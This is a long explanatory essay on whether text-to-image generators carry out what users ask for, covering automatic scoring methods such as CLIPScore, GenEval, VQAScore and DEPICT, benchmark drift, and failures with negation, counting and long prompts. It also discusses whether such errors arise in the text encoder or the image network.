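OpenAI's newest models make a more direct test possible. The *GPT-Image-2.6 prompting guide* describes a "complexity" setting that controls how much the model plans before it renders the image, and a separate setting for visual detail. *Image generation* shows one football scene at three levels of planning for readers to compare the trophy, the uniforms and the position of a sign. A researcher could run several hundred prompts at each level while keeping the visual detail setting constant. If errors fell steeply as planning increased, those prompts had needed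 more planning. If errors hardly changed, more of the same planning would be unlikely to help, and the errors might arise in rendering.

A model with better language ability can also infer some of what users leave out. If the café owner had added "for our menu", a capable model might have inferred the upright format and the plain background. With those two details right and the sugar gone, the picture would have had eight of the ten details the owner wanted instead of five. It would still have lacked the view from above and the blue china.

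A more inventive model may also add things. Willison's picture includes a road sign that reads "WHY ARE YOU LIKE THIS", which Willison confirmed was not in the prompt. Some users would be delighted with the joke and others would want it removed, and nothing in the prompt indicated which kind of user had written it.

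## How a match is measured

Willison's unrequested road sign would not lower the picture's score on a test that covers only the things a prompt mentions, but it might lower the score a lot if someone compared the picture with the one Willison had imagined. Some of the disagreement between the four views comes from such differences in measurement. Alexander asked whether any of ten pictures was right in every detail, Conwell and Ullman counted how often people accepted a picture, and the raters in Xie and colleagues' prompt logs scored beauty.

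Human judges are slow and expensive, so most published scores come from software. These scores depend on the model that judges the pictures as well as the one that made them.

### Comparing embeddings

The simplest method uses CLIP to turn the prompt and the picture into embeddings and measures how closely they point in the same direction. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, defined the score as

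$$\text{CLIPScore} = 2.5 \times \max(\cos(c, v),\, 0)$$

Here *c* is the embedding of the text and *v* is the embedding of the image. Their cosine is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. In practice the cosine rarely went above 0.4, so multiplying it by 2.5 stretches the scores over the range from 0 to 1.

Hessel and colleagues built CLIPScore to grade machine-written captions for photographs, and it did that well. Given a true caption and a copy with one wrong noun, such as "motorcycle" for "bicycle", it gave the true one a higher score 87% of the time. But a wrong noun can be detected without considering word order. *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* (Lin, Pathak and colleagues, 2024) reports that CLIPScore did worse on Winoground, a test in which each item has two images and two easily confused captions. It matched both pairs correctly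 in 7.8% of items, compared with 16.7% for guessing and 85.5% for people.

This is a serious weakness when testing whether generators lose the relations between words. If the generator also uses CLIP as its text encoder, a CLIP-based measure is likely to miss the errors that the encoder causes.

### Detecting objects

An object detector can show which part of a picture is wrong. *GENEVAL* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) uses 553 short prompts, written from templates, that cover single objects, pairs, counts, colours and positions. The detector draws a box around each object it recognises, and a program counts the boxes and compares the positions of their centres. To check a colour, the program cuts out the object, replaces the background with grey and has CLIP choose among colour names. A picture passes only if it meets every requirement in the prompt.

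In 2023 GenEval agreed with human judges 83% of the time, close to the 88% rate at which the judges agreed with one another. Its known errors involved clip art, overlapping objects and objects with holes. *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) adds that a correctly drawn image of a suitcase under a table would probably fail GenEval's test, because the bounding boxes of the two objects overlap too much.

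Kamath and colleagues then repeated the comparison with eight generators released over several years, with three people judging each image. These are five of the results:

| Generator | GenEval's score | Human judges' score |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8% | 42.5% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6% | 77.0% |
| Bagel | 78.8% | 87.7% |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4% | 93.1% |

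GenEval's detector was trained on a fixed set of photographs, in which dining tables usually appear from above with chairs or people around them. It mistook a dining table in a newer generator's picture for a bench. As the generators' pictures became less like those photographs, the detector made more mistakes, a problem that Kamath and colleagues call *benchmark drift*. For Gemini the error reached 17.7 points, while papers often reported gains of two or three points on this test. GenEval ranked Gemini below Bagel, but human judges ranked Gemini higher.

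The drift made generators look worse than they were, so anyone who relied on GenEval would have underestimated the progress that Alexander predicted. With rewritten prompts, the judges accepted about 95% or more of the images from each of the four newest generators, which left almost no room for their scores to differ.

### Asking questions about the picture

A vision-language model takes an image and a question and produces an answer, so it can check things that a detector has no category for. *TIFA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses one to score pictures against their prompts. For "a photo of three dogs", the language model GPT-3 picks out the elements of the prompt and writes two questions about each, such as "Are there three dogs?" and "How many dogs are there?" Another language model answers the questions from the prompt alone, and the system discards any question where its answer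 disagrees with GPT-3's. The vision-language model then answers the remaining questions from the picture, and the score is the share it gets right. TIFA's correlation with human ratings was 0.60, compared with 0.33 for CLIPScore.

Splitting up a prompt can lose the connections between its parts. From "someone talks on the phone happily while another person sits angrily", a later method of this kind produced the questions "is the someone happy?" and "is there another person?" A picture with the two moods swapped would pass both. Lin and colleagues therefore ask a single question about the whole prompt:

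$$\text{VQAScore} = P\big(\text{“Yes”} \mid \text{image},\ \text{“Does this figure show ‘\{prompt\}’? Please answer yes or no.”}\big)$$

VQAScore is the probability that the vision-language model assigns to the answer "Yes". For the prompt "the moon is over the cow", the model might give "Yes" a probability of 0.9 when the moon is on top and 0.2 when the cow is on top. VQAScore keeps the prompt intact, but a score of 0.6 does not show what is wrong with a picture, and one small mismatch with a long prompt may hardly lower the score.

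Negation causes trouble for separate questions. Many systems now ask only yes-or-no questions and count "yes" as the right answer to all of them. For the café owner's prompt, such a system might ask "Is there sugar?" and then reward the picture for its sugar cubes. Ramos, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *DEPICT*, remove this assumption by having the model answer each question twice, once from the picture and once from the prompt alone. The score for a question is the probability that the two answers agree:

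$$a = p_{\text{image}}\, p_{\text{prompt}} + \bar{p}_{\text{image}}\, \bar{p}_{\text{prompt}}$$

Each *p* is the probability of "yes" and each *p̄* is the probability of "no". If the answer to "Is there sugar?" has a 5% chance of being "yes" based on the prompt and a 90% chance based on the picture with the sugar cubes, the agreement is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.14. The old rule would have given 0.9.

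Ramos and colleagues tested several methods with the same vision-language model, Qwen3.5-27B. The ratings come from GenAI-Bench, which Lin and colleagues built from 1,600 prompts supplied by graphic designers.

| Method | Correlation with human ratings | Accuracy on captions with negation |
|---|---|---|
| Separate questions, "yes" always right | 0.55 | 19% |
| Separate questions, compared with the prompt | 0.67 | 88% |
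| One question about the whole prompt (VQAScore) | 0.70 | 85% |
| DEPICT, which averages the two methods above | 0.72 | 87% |

CLIPScore's published correlation on the same benchmark is 0.17. VQAScore's correlation depends on the judging model. It was only 0.55 with the model that Lin and colleagues first used, so two VQAScores are comparable only if the same model produced them. Replacing the detector with a vision-language model doesn't end the problem of drift either. Kamath and colleagues found that VQAScore agreed less well with people on images from generators released after the judging model, and that asking separate questions held up better.

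### Why long prompts fail more often

If a generator gets each detail right 95% of the time, and its mistakes are independent of each other, it will get every detail in a ten-detail prompt right about 60% of the time (0.95<sup>10</sup>).

| Chance of getting each detail right | All 3 right | All 6 right | All 10 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 97% | 94% | 90% |
| 95% | 86% | 74% | 60% |
| 85% | 61% | 38% | 20% |

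A generator can therefore fail most long prompts without having any special difficulty with length. Marcus's stage scene had five characters, each with an oddity, which makes ten details without counting the characters' order on the stage. If GPT-4o had got each detail right 95% of the time, it would have failed four times in a row about 2.6% of the time. At 85%, it would have done so about 42% of the time. The failures suggest that GPT-4o was unreliable with such details, but do not show that it was unable to combine them.

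Kamath and colleagues designed GenEval 2 to separate these possibilities. Its 800 prompts contain three to ten elements each, with 100 prompts of each length. An element is an object, a property, a number or a relation. Templates combine the elements at random, so the longest prompts include "seven purple flamingos playing with a green sheep behind five metal croissants". The test gives one score for the share of elements that are right and another for the share of prompts with every element right.

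For the generator that did best in the human evaluation, the judges accepted 85.3% of the elements but only 35.8% of the whole prompts. Nearly all of this difference arises because a prompt is accepted only if every element is right. If each element had an independent 85.3% chance of being right, about 38% of prompts with this mix of lengths would be accepted. In practice, errors are not quite independent or equally likely. When a cow is missing, its colour and position are also marked wrong, which concentrates the errors in fewer pictures and raises the share of perfect ones. Numbers and relations go wrong more often than objects do, which lowers that share.

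To score GenEval 2 automatically, Kamath and colleagues ask a vision-language model one question about each element of the prompt and average the probabilities of the right answers. To score the whole prompt, they use the geometric mean instead, because one low probability lowers it more than it lowers an ordinary average. A correct picture got a higher score than an incorrect one 94.5% of the time, compared with 92.4% for VQAScore and 91.6% for TIFA.

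The geometric mean is still lenient. If nine elements have a probability of 0.95 and the tenth has 0.05, the picture is almost certainly wrong, yet it scores 0.71. For all eight generators, the automatic figure was higher than the share of prompts the judges accepted. For Gemini, it was 44.6% against 31.0%. *EPIC* (Mun, Cho and Ok, 2026) is among the papers that report this mean as an estimate of accuracy on whole prompts. Such figures probably overstate how often a user would get everything in the prompt.

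### Checking the scores against people

A score that ranks generators sensibly over hundreds of pictures can be nearly useless for a single picture, because random errors cancel out only when scores are averaged. Pramanik, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) tested three automatic measures picture by picture, including their own, SANEval. SANEval uses a language model to list the objects in a prompt along with synonyms, so that its detector can find an albatross by searching for a "large bird". It then crops each object and prompts a vision-language model with an open question, such as "What color is the dress?"

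Four people rated 500 pairs of prompts and images from 1 to 5, and their ratings for each pair were averaged and rounded to a whole number. The correlation with these averages was 0.222 for SANEval, −0.016 for CompBench++ and −0.030 for GenEval. CompBench++ and GenEval, the two established benchmarks, both did worst on counting, with correlations below −0.2. The comparison left out objects that their detectors had no category for, so missing categories cannot fully explain their low correlations.

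SANEval's lead is real but small. A correlation of 0.222 accounts for about 5% of the variation in the ratings, and with unrounded averages it fell to 0.104, or about 1%. Rounding discards information and would normally weaken a correlation, so a result that doubles with rounding is fragile. The raters agreed closely, so careless rating probably doesn't explain the weak correlation. But if most of the pictures got similar ratings, there was little variation for any measure to track.

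Human ratings also depend on the question raters are asked. Kamath and colleagues asked separately whether the picture matched the prompt and whether its objects were well formed, so that an ugly picture would not lose marks for accuracy. Preference rankings such as Image Arena do not separate the two. In *CAST*, Yu and Lu (2026) compared PickScore, a model trained on human preferences, with GenEval 2's automatic scores on about 308,000 images. When the two measures ranked a pair of images for the same prompt, they agreed between 52.5% and 56.7% of the time, only slightly more often than chance. No people judged these images, so part of the disagreement may come from errors in the two measures. Still, a generator could climb a preference ranking by making more attractive pictures without following prompts any better.

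In *GenArena*, Li, Qu and colleagues (2026) found that vision-language models gave inconsistent grades when they marked the same edited picture several times, but were more consistent when they chose between two pictures. On one set of editing tasks, a ranking based on these choices had a correlation of 0.86 with a public ranking based on human votes, compared with 0.36 for a ranking based on grades. However, a ranking doesn't measure how often even the best generator leaves out something the user wanted.

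### From the prompt to the intent

Every measure so far compares the output with the prompt, because the prompt is written down and the intent usually is not. Someone who has only the café owner's seven words cannot tell that the blue china is missing, and better detectors or more careful judges would not change that.

Checking a picture against its prompt word by word can even reward a misreading, such as a literal waterfall in response to "a bride with a waterfall of hair". *Presence Is Not Faithfulness* (2026) proposes a test for figurative prompts in which a vision-language model answers four questions about each picture: whether the real subject is visible, whether the picture avoids showing the figure of speech as an object, whether the scene is plausible and whether it conveys the meaning. This test comes closer to measuring what the user meant, but only when a reader can work out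 that meaning from the prompt.

To measure the rest, researchers need to know what the user wanted independently of what the user typed. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) supplied the intent themselves. They showed each of 1,893 people one of 15 pictures and asked them to try at least ten times to reproduce it, with a bonus for those who came closest. Participants used DALL-E 2, DALL-E 3 or a version of DALL-E 3 that rewrote their prompts without telling them. The researchers generated ten images from each prompt and averaged how similar the images' CLIP embeddings were to the target's.

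In this task, people using DALL-E 3 produced images closer to the target than people using DALL-E 2 did. To find out why, Jahani and colleagues ran the prompts written for DALL-E 2 on DALL-E 3. The old prompts achieved 51% of the improvement, so that share was due to the better model. The other 49% came from people writing different prompts for DALL-E 3.

Automatic rewriting erased 58% of the gain from DALL-E 3. In Kamath and colleagues' audit of GenEval, however, rewriting raised human judges' scores for all six generators tested with it. The two studies used different generators and rewriters, so the contrast is only suggestive, but the difference in tasks could explain it. When a GenEval prompt specifies only a bench, any bench the rewriter describes will do. Someone copying a particular picture wants one specific bench, and the details the rewriter adds can make the result less like it.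 Rewriting could therefore raise prompt fidelity while lowering intent fidelity.

A target picture is an imperfect substitute for a real intent. Participants could see a finished version of what they were after, so they did not have to work out what they wanted. The comparison also covers everything visible in the target, including details that a real user would be happy to see changed. CLIP embeddings can also miss differences in arrangement, although a second measure closer to human judgements of similarity gave consistent results.

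A fairer measurement for the café owner would start with a list, written before the first picture appears, of the details the owner wants and how important each one is. The owner, or someone else who has the list, would then mark the picture against it. Researchers can also write the list themselves and hide it from the system to test whether clarifying questions bring the details out. A list made in advance will miss any preference the owner has not yet formed, so researchers would need to ask for a second list after the picture appears. Marking the same picture against both lists would show how much of the remaining gap came from a change in what the owner wanted.

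## Do the newest generators still misread plain requests?

The café owner's prompt plainly said "no sugar", but the generator still drew sugar cubes. If most of the gap between intent and output comes from what users leave out, the newest generators should now carry out nearly everything that a short prompt states. People who expect better language models to close the gap predict the same. If generators cannot combine words properly, or have learned associations rather than concepts, even the newest ones should still make mistakes when a request is unfamiliar or contradicts what pictures usually show.

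Study results go out of date quickly. OpenAI released three versions of its image model in 2026, while most of the images in that year's largest studies came from older or open models.

### Errors that have largely gone

In November 2024, ChatGPT failed to fulfil 11 of Davis's 17 image requests within three attempts, by his later count. He and Marcus had counted 13 failures at the time, and several pictures were borderline. *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications* describes how Davis repeated the requests in July 2025 with a newer version of ChatGPT, which used GPT-4o's built-in generator. Only four of the 11 failed again.

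One of the successes was a picture of a violin with strings but no bridge, the small piece of wood that holds the strings up. In 2024, Davis got almost the same picture three times, always with the bridge in place, although ChatGPT correctly wrote that the strings would lie flat without it. In 2025, the first picture was correct.

GPT-4o still failed to draw a white bicycle with no wheels. The first picture had a front wheel and a broken chain, so Davis asked for a frame with no wheels and an unbroken chain. By the third attempt he objected only to the chain, and he concluded that the system had no idea that a bicycle chain forms a loop. A coffee cup full of holes was still full of coffee, and a new request for a bicycle with both pedals visible produced unusable pedals. In all three cases GPT-4o followed most of the words but got wrong how the object works. An aeroplane with eagle's wings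 was a more ordinary misreading, because the plane kept its own wings as well.

Davis ran each request once, so his results cannot show how reliably GPT-4o draws a violin without a bridge. They also don't apply to the models that OpenAI has released since. For *Qwen-Image-Bench* (May 2026), professional annotators rated 18 generators from 1 to 10 on how well their pictures matched the prompts. GPT Image 1, from the GPT-4o generation, averaged 5.5. GPT Image 1.5 averaged 7.6, and GPT Image 2, the model behind ChatGPT Images 2.0, averaged 9.0. Google's Nano Banana 2 and Nano Banana Pro scored 8.8 and 8.7.

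This is the best evidence that current commercial models handle ordinary requests well, because the prompts reflect real design work in areas such as games, products and fashion. But an average of 9 doesn't rule out missing details. The annotators also gave each generator similar marks for accuracy, quality and beauty, so they may have rated attractive pictures as more accurate than they were.

Prompts that only name one or two objects now cause little trouble. *Mage-Flow* (July 2026) lists Nano Banana Pro at 100% for single objects and 96% for pairs on the original GenEval. Its scores of 71% for counting and 65% for giving each of two objects the requested colour are harder to interpret, because GenEval's detector often rejects correct pictures by newer generators. When Mun and colleagues had GPT-5.5 re-examine 227 pictures that GenEval had marked wrong, it judged 190 (84%) to be correct.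 Those pictures came from their own system, not Nano Banana Pro, and no human checked GPT-5.5's judgments.

### Errors that return as details accumulate

Good generators still make mistakes on longer prompts. *GEMS* (He, Huang and colleagues, March 2026) reported that Nano Banana 2 scored 63.4 on GenEval 2, whose prompts contain three to ten elements each. The original Nano Banana (Gemini 2.5 Flash Image) had scored 44.6. *Look Back to Move Forward* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, October 2026) compared these scores with that of GenRevisit, a system that checks and corrects an open generator's pictures.

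| System | Whole prompts | Objects | Properties | Positions | Numbers | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana | 44.6 | 99.0 | 91.4 | 70.2 | 70.1 | 86.7 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 63.4 | 97.0 | 95.1 | 83.7 | 76.4 | 56.1 |
| Qwen-Image-2512, an open model | 29.0 | 97.9 | 65.2 | 58.1 | 66.9 | 22.1 |
| Qwen-Image-2512 with GenRevisit | 84.3 | 99.4 | 97.2 | 92.5 | 90.3 | 53.9 |

The objects almost always appear, and Nano Banana 2 gets most properties and positions right. Its low score for actions may be misleading. Different research groups scored the two Google models, and it would be odd for a newer model to improve on properties, positions and numbers while getting so much worse at actions. The figures for whole prompts are probably too high, since human judges gave the original Nano Banana lower scores than the automatic scoring did.

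After each picture, GenRevisit checks every requirement in the prompt, and a language model that can view images then chooses which earlier picture to edit and what to change. The system makes up to five pictures per prompt, and made 2.6 on average. Its final GenEval 2 score may be somewhat inflated, because it submits the picture that does best on the formula GenEval 2 uses, and so may select pictures that the formula overrates. On GenEval++, a separate test, GenRevisit scored 89.3, compared with 77.5 for Nano Banana 2 alone.

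Some of the benefit of such systems comes from having more attempts. In tests by He and colleagues, another open model, Z-Image-Turbo, scored 31.0 with one picture per prompt and 43.5 when a program made several and kept the best. With their own system, which rewrites the prompt after each failure, it scored 63.5. Extra attempts alone therefore account for roughly 12 points of the 32-point gain. The rest suggests that the generator could draw many of the missing details once a language model had pointed them out.

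*NegT2IBench* (Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues, October 2026) tested eleven configurations of open models on short prompts with different numbers of statements about colour, material, position and size. The results help show whether details interfere with one another or whether the chances of error simply add up. FLUX.2-dev got 76% of pictures right when the prompt made one positive statement and 50% when it made two, compared with about 58% (0.76 × 0.76) if the two statements succeeded independently.

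For the nine newer configurations, the result was between eight points below this prediction and one point above it. Prompts with two relations also name a third object, which adds another chance for error. The prediction is also slightly too low, because it averages over easy and hard kinds of statement. Details may therefore interfere with one another a little, but independent errors would produce most of the decline. The decline is still steep, and with two positive and two negative statements, no configuration got more than 8.4% of its pictures right.

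Numbers are a special case because every extra object can go missing or merge with its neighbour. *NumBench* (Wadhwa, Vatsa and colleagues, August 2026) tested nine systems on requests for 1 to 100 objects. Its score starts at 1 and falls in proportion to the error, so a picture of 15 raccoons would score 0.75 if the request was for 20. When the request was for one kind of object, no commercial system reached 0.75 for numbers up to 25 or exceeded 0.16 for numbers from 76 to 100. FLUX.2-dev's score fell from 0.56 to 0.08 between the same two ranges.

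Wadhwa and colleagues offer a simple model of why large numbers are so hard. Suppose a picture has room for *M* separate objects, and the generator places *n* objects independently and at random. Two objects that land in the same place merge into one. The expected number of lost objects is then approximately

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2M}$$

With 200 places, a request for ten objects produces about 0.2 too few on average, and all ten appear about 80% of the time. A request for 20 produces about 0.9 too few, and all 20 appear only 37% of the time. Doubling the request therefore roughly quadruples the shortfall. Placing the objects in a coordinated way should reduce it, and systems did score higher when the prompt asked for a grid (0.45) than for a scene (0.31) or a random arrangement (0.32). A grid may also help by making the objects easier for the detectors to find. The model cannot explain why generators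 sometimes draw too many objects.

NumBench is weak evidence about the best current systems. Its OpenAI pictures came from DALL-E 3 in early 2025, and the other commercial pictures date from various points up to July 2026. Half of its prompts ask for flaws such as blur or overlap, which an ordinary user would rarely want. The scoring is also strict because it weights each detected object by the detector's confidence, so ten clearly drawn cats, each detected with 80% confidence, would count as eight. Above 50 objects, even the human counters often disagreed, so the lowest scores show only that the pictures had become too crowded to count reliably.

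### Leaving something out

Generators often handle negation badly even when the prompt contains only one statement. Elfatairy and colleagues compared requests such as "a red cup" and "a non-red cup". Both required a cup, so a generator could not pass by leaving it out. Nine of the eleven configurations did worse on the negative statement. FLUX.2-klein-9B, for example, fell from 73% to 29%. The two exceptions were versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5, the oldest model in the test, which did poorly on both kinds of statement.

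Average accuracy fell from 85% to 31% for colours, but only from 46% to 43% for "near" and "far". Generators ignoring "non-red" cannot explain much of the drop for colours, because most cups are not red and the pictures would usually pass anyway. Missing cups cannot explain much of it either, because they would have lowered the 85% as well. Mentioning a colour therefore seems to make it appear in the picture even when the prompt rules it out. Elfatairy and colleagues did not confirm this by also requesting "a cup" with no colour mentioned. Of all failed statements, positive and negative, 41.5% failed because the picture showed what the prompt had forbidden.

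Giving Stable Diffusion 1.5 a text encoder designed to handle negation raised its overall accuracy only from 14.5% to 14.9%. The two versions also ran with different guidance scales, so the comparison does not isolate the encoder's effect.

Few people would type "a non-red cup" when they could name the colour they want. Gautam, Bharati and colleagues (2026), in *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts*, used more natural sentences and included some commercial models. Their November study compares pictures from pairs of prompts, such as one with a tiger in a jungle clearing and one with the tiger absent. Three recognition programs estimate how strongly the tiger appears in each picture, on a scale from 0 to 1. The score is the median estimate for the first picture minus the median for the second. In principle, a generator that always obeyed would score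 1.

| Model | Pairs of prompts | Score |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2-klein-9B | about 152,000 | 0.038 |
| Qwen-Image-2512 | about 152,000 | 0.031 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo | about 152,000 | 0.020 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 1,200 | 0.093 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 717 | 0.090 |
| Midjourney v7 | 228 | 0.027 |

The scores are more useful for comparing models than for estimating how often the models succeed. Two of the three programs give nearly the same estimates for both pictures in a pair, which pulls every score towards zero. The human check is easier to interpret. Annotators examined pictures from FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image-2512 and saw the forbidden thing, property or relation in 87% of those made from negative prompts.

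GPT-Image-1.5 did better than the open models on the same prompts, scoring 0.093 against their average of 0.027. But commercial models made only 4,290 of the study's 916,272 images, and the annotators saw none of the commercial images.

Gautam and colleagues also looked for reversals, in which the tiger appears only when the prompt forbids it. They found five among roughly 456,000 comparisons with open models and none with commercial ones. The count is low partly because few pairs could qualify. A reversal requires the tiger to be missing when the prompt asks for it, and its estimated presence was low enough for that in only about 0.6% of pairs. Still, the finding helps describe the usual error, which is to draw nearly the same picture for both prompts, as if the negation were missing.

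Neither negation study tested GPT-Image-2, GPT-Image-2.5 or Nano Banana Pro. GPT-4o generated a violin without a bridge, so a commercial model could already leave out a familiar part in 2025. But one success isn't enough to estimate how often a model released in late 2026 would give the café owner an image of tea without sugar.

### Scenes that have to be worked out

*GenOlympiad*, an October test by Hu, Bell and Zheng (2026), includes the newest commercial models. Its 801 prompts were chosen for their difficulty and describe scenes such as a compass on a boat with its needle pointing at the setting sun, or 23 dice that add up to 131. A vision-language model first answers easy questions about each generated picture, such as whether it contains many dice. If the picture passes, the system marks the relevant objects with boxes or lines, and a program counts or measures them. Under the strict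 score, a picture succeeds only if it meets every hard requirement. The system's verdicts matched the majority of human annotators on 95% of 365 questions.

| System | All prompts | Hidden calculations | Quantities and precision | Scenes that defy common sense | Space and perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 23.9% | 38.1% | 17.1% | 27.8% | 11.2% |
| GPT-Image-2.5 | 14.9% | 6.5% | 13.2% | 23.0% | 18.4% |
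| GPT-Image-2.5 with prompts rewritten by GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.0% | 55.8% | 24.3% | 33.0% | 12.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra, writing code that draws the picture | 40.5% | 58.4% | 40.8% | 38.4% | 26.7% |

Hu and colleagues point out that these figures are not error rates for everyday requests. Each prompt has 2.2 hard requirements on average, so Nano Banana Pro's 23.9% is consistent with meeting each requirement slightly more than half the time. Many of the prompts also test more than reading. A person who fully understood the request for 23 dice would still have to work out a combination that adds up to 131.

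When GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote prompts before they went to GPT-Image-2.5, success on those with hidden calculations rose from 6.5% to 55.8%. The image model could evidently draw many of the answers once another model had worked them out. PromptEnhancer-32B, a smaller rewriting model, made almost no difference overall, so the gain depended on how capable the rewriter was. But rewriting did not help with space and perspective, where the strict score fell from 18.4% to 12.5%.

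GPT-6 Astra did best by writing a program that places each object, although its pictures were less attractive than GPT-Image-2.5's. It still failed most of the prompts about quantities and precision, despite having direct control over how many objects appeared.

OpenAI's image models have improved on the test, from 5.2% for GPT-Image-1 to 6.0% for GPT-Image-1.5, 10.2% for GPT-Image-2 and 14.9% for GPT-Image-2.5. Images 2.6 came out too late to be included.

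### What each view can claim

The high ratings for GPT Image 2 and Nano Banana 2 on realistic design prompts are some evidence for the view that users are disappointed because of what they leave out of their prompts. If a generator carries out most of what users write, omissions must account for more of the remaining gap, unless the generator also gets better at guessing what users left out. But none of these tests recorded what users wanted beyond the prompt, so they cannot show that omissions cause the disappointment.

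The evidence for a general failure to combine words has weakened. Nano Banana 2 handles most positions correctly, and its decline on longer prompts is close to what independent errors would produce. Negation is the best remaining example, since "red" and "non-red" ought to have opposite effects, but the clearest evidence of it comes from open models. The negation results also support the association view, because the forbidden colour often appears when the prompt mentions it. Davis's broken bicycle chain supports that view in a different way, since GPT-4o could draw the usual parts of a bicycle without representing how they work together.

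Progress from one model to the next and the gains from checking and rewriting both support the view that better language models will close the gap. Supporters of this view still have to explain why rewriting did not improve results for space and perspective, and to show that the newest models can handle negation. A model that follows a page of instructions would still fail the café owner if it added the sugar.

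Researchers could settle this by running a random sample of several hundred real user prompts on the newest commercial models and having people judge the results. They would then change one detail of a prompt at a time. In the café example, they could compare "a cup of tea with no sugar" with "a cup of tea with sugar" and with a request that doesn't mention sugar. If sugar usually appeared after "with sugar" and almost never after "no sugar", the model would be following the instruction.

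The same researchers could lengthen each prompt from one detail to ten, using familiar arrangements in one version and unfamiliar ones in another. If both versions succeeded equally often at every length, there would be little for the composition and association views to explain, even if long prompts still failed often. If the unfamiliar versions kept failing more often through several generations of models, better language ability alone would not be closing the gap between the two.

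## Is the fault in reading the prompt or in drawing the image?

The sugar cubes beside the café owner's tea could come from two faults. The text encoder might turn "sugar" and "no sugar" into nearly the same numbers, so the difference never reaches the rest of the generator. Or the numbers might differ, but the network that makes the image might draw sugar anyway. A better encoder would help only with the first fault. Models that reason before drawing can fail in a third way, by describing the right picture and then drawing a different one.

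The finished image looks the same in all three cases, so researchers have to examine one stage at a time. They can look for the missing information inside the encoder, change the encoding while keeping the image network the same, or test whether a multimodal model (one that handles both text and images) can describe what it fails to draw.

### What the encoding contains

To find out what an encoding contains, researchers train a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts a fact about the prompt from the embeddings alone. If a probe can correctly predict whether the tea should come with sugar, the encoder has preserved that fact.

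*When Chekhov's Gun Fires Anyway* (Huang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies a wider version of the sugar problem. Each of its 698 prompts mentions something that the picture should not simply show, because the prompt rules it out, a character only imagines it, it is part of a comparison, or it is out of view. Given "The coach is as fierce as a tiger", Google's Gemini put a tiger on the team's emblem. The eight generators in the study made this kind of mistake in 41% to 73% of their images. The rates are high partly because Gemini had already failed at least once on most of the prompts.

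Probes on the encoder's output could distinguish requests for a thing from mere mentions of it, except in the prompts about viewpoint. Yet the image network gave a mentioned thing almost as much attention as a requested one. It gave less attention to words that should have kept the thing out of the scene, such as "without" and "dreams", than to ordinary words. For most of these prompts, the fault therefore seems to arise after the encoder.

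*Vision-Language Binding in In-Context Image Generation* (2026) points out that a successful probe doesn't prove that the image network uses the information. A failed probe is also hard to interpret. *Prompt Reinjection* (2026) examined newer image networks, which keep processing the text alongside the image, and found that details of the prompt became harder to recover in the deeper layers. The paper acknowledges that the network may only have reorganised the information into a form that probes cannot read. Still, the image network could lose parts of a prompt even if the encoder had preserved them.

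### Changing the encoding but not the generator

Spingarn, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think*, tested how much of the text encoding an image network needs. They replaced each word's embedding with an average of its embeddings in unrelated sentences where it had the same position. The average preserves the word's usual meaning and its place in the prompt, but nothing about the words around it. In "a white box on a black box", for example, the embedding of each "box" no longer contains information about its colour.

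The researchers tried this with SD3, FLUX.1 Schnell and FLUX.2 Klein. A vision-language model judged the results about as good as images made from the full encoding, even for prompts about counting, colours and positions. The generators also distinguished "a white box on a black box" from "a black box on a white box". The image network itself must therefore match each colour to its box. If so, an encoder that represents grammar better will change little unless developers also train the image network to use the extra information.

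The test is more informative about successes than failures. If neither image matches the prompt, the judge can call them equal, and the comparison does not show which stage caused the error.

Older generators that rely on CLIP seem to depend more on the encoder. *Improving Compositional Attribute Binding in Text-to-Image Generative Models via Enhanced Text Embeddings* (2024) found that versions of Stable Diffusion could correctly draw scenes with several objects and properties when given a better embedding than CLIP's. Training a single linear layer on CLIP's output also improved the results significantly. Such a layer cannot add information about the prompt, so CLIP's output must already have contained at least some of what was missing from the images, in a form that the image network used badly.

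### Restoring an earlier stage of the encoding

Some objects have one famous appearance, which makes them hard to generate in any other form. Asked for a knitted Mona Lisa, an octagon-shaped Earth or a glass Saturn, Stable Diffusion 3.0 drew a painted portrait, a round Earth and an opaque Saturn. *Intermediate Text Representation Guided Text-to-Image Generation for Enhancing One-and-Only Alignment* (Won, Yazdan Parast and colleagues, June 2026) argues that the encoder, which processes a prompt through a stack of layers, often registers the unusual word at first and then loses it. After the first layers, the embeddings still differ clearly from word to word. Later layers blend them into a representation of the whole sentence, and the differences shrink.

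The remedy adds some of the earlier version back to the final encoding:

$$\tilde{c} = c_f + \lambda\, c_h$$

Here *c<sub>f</sub>* is the encoder's normal output, *c<sub>h</sub>* is the version from an earlier layer and *λ* sets how much of *c<sub>h</sub>* to add. Won and colleagues set *λ* to 0.2 and took *c<sub>h</sub>* from the first layer, because early layers worked best on these prompts. The method needs no retraining, and it gives the image network the mixture only during the early denoising steps, when the layout forms. At each step the system predicts the finished image, and it returns to the normal encoding when the changes from one prediction to the next stop growing.

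Won and colleagues wrote 504 prompts for planets, landmarks and artworks with the wrong shape, material, pattern or style, and also used existing prompt sets. The table gives VQAScores as percentages.

| Prompts | SD 3.0 alone | SD 3.0 with the first layer added | SD 2.1 alone | SD 2.1 with the first layer added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 504 altered objects | 62.5 | 70.7 | 59.6 | 62.1 |
| Landmarks in the wrong material | 52.5 | 71.6 | 51.6 | 51.4 |
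| Scenes that defy common sense | 77.8 | 80.2 | 62.9 | 64.1 |
| General prompts from existing datasets | 86.6 | 87.1 | – | – |
| General prompts written by a language model | 74.4 | 74.8 | – | – |

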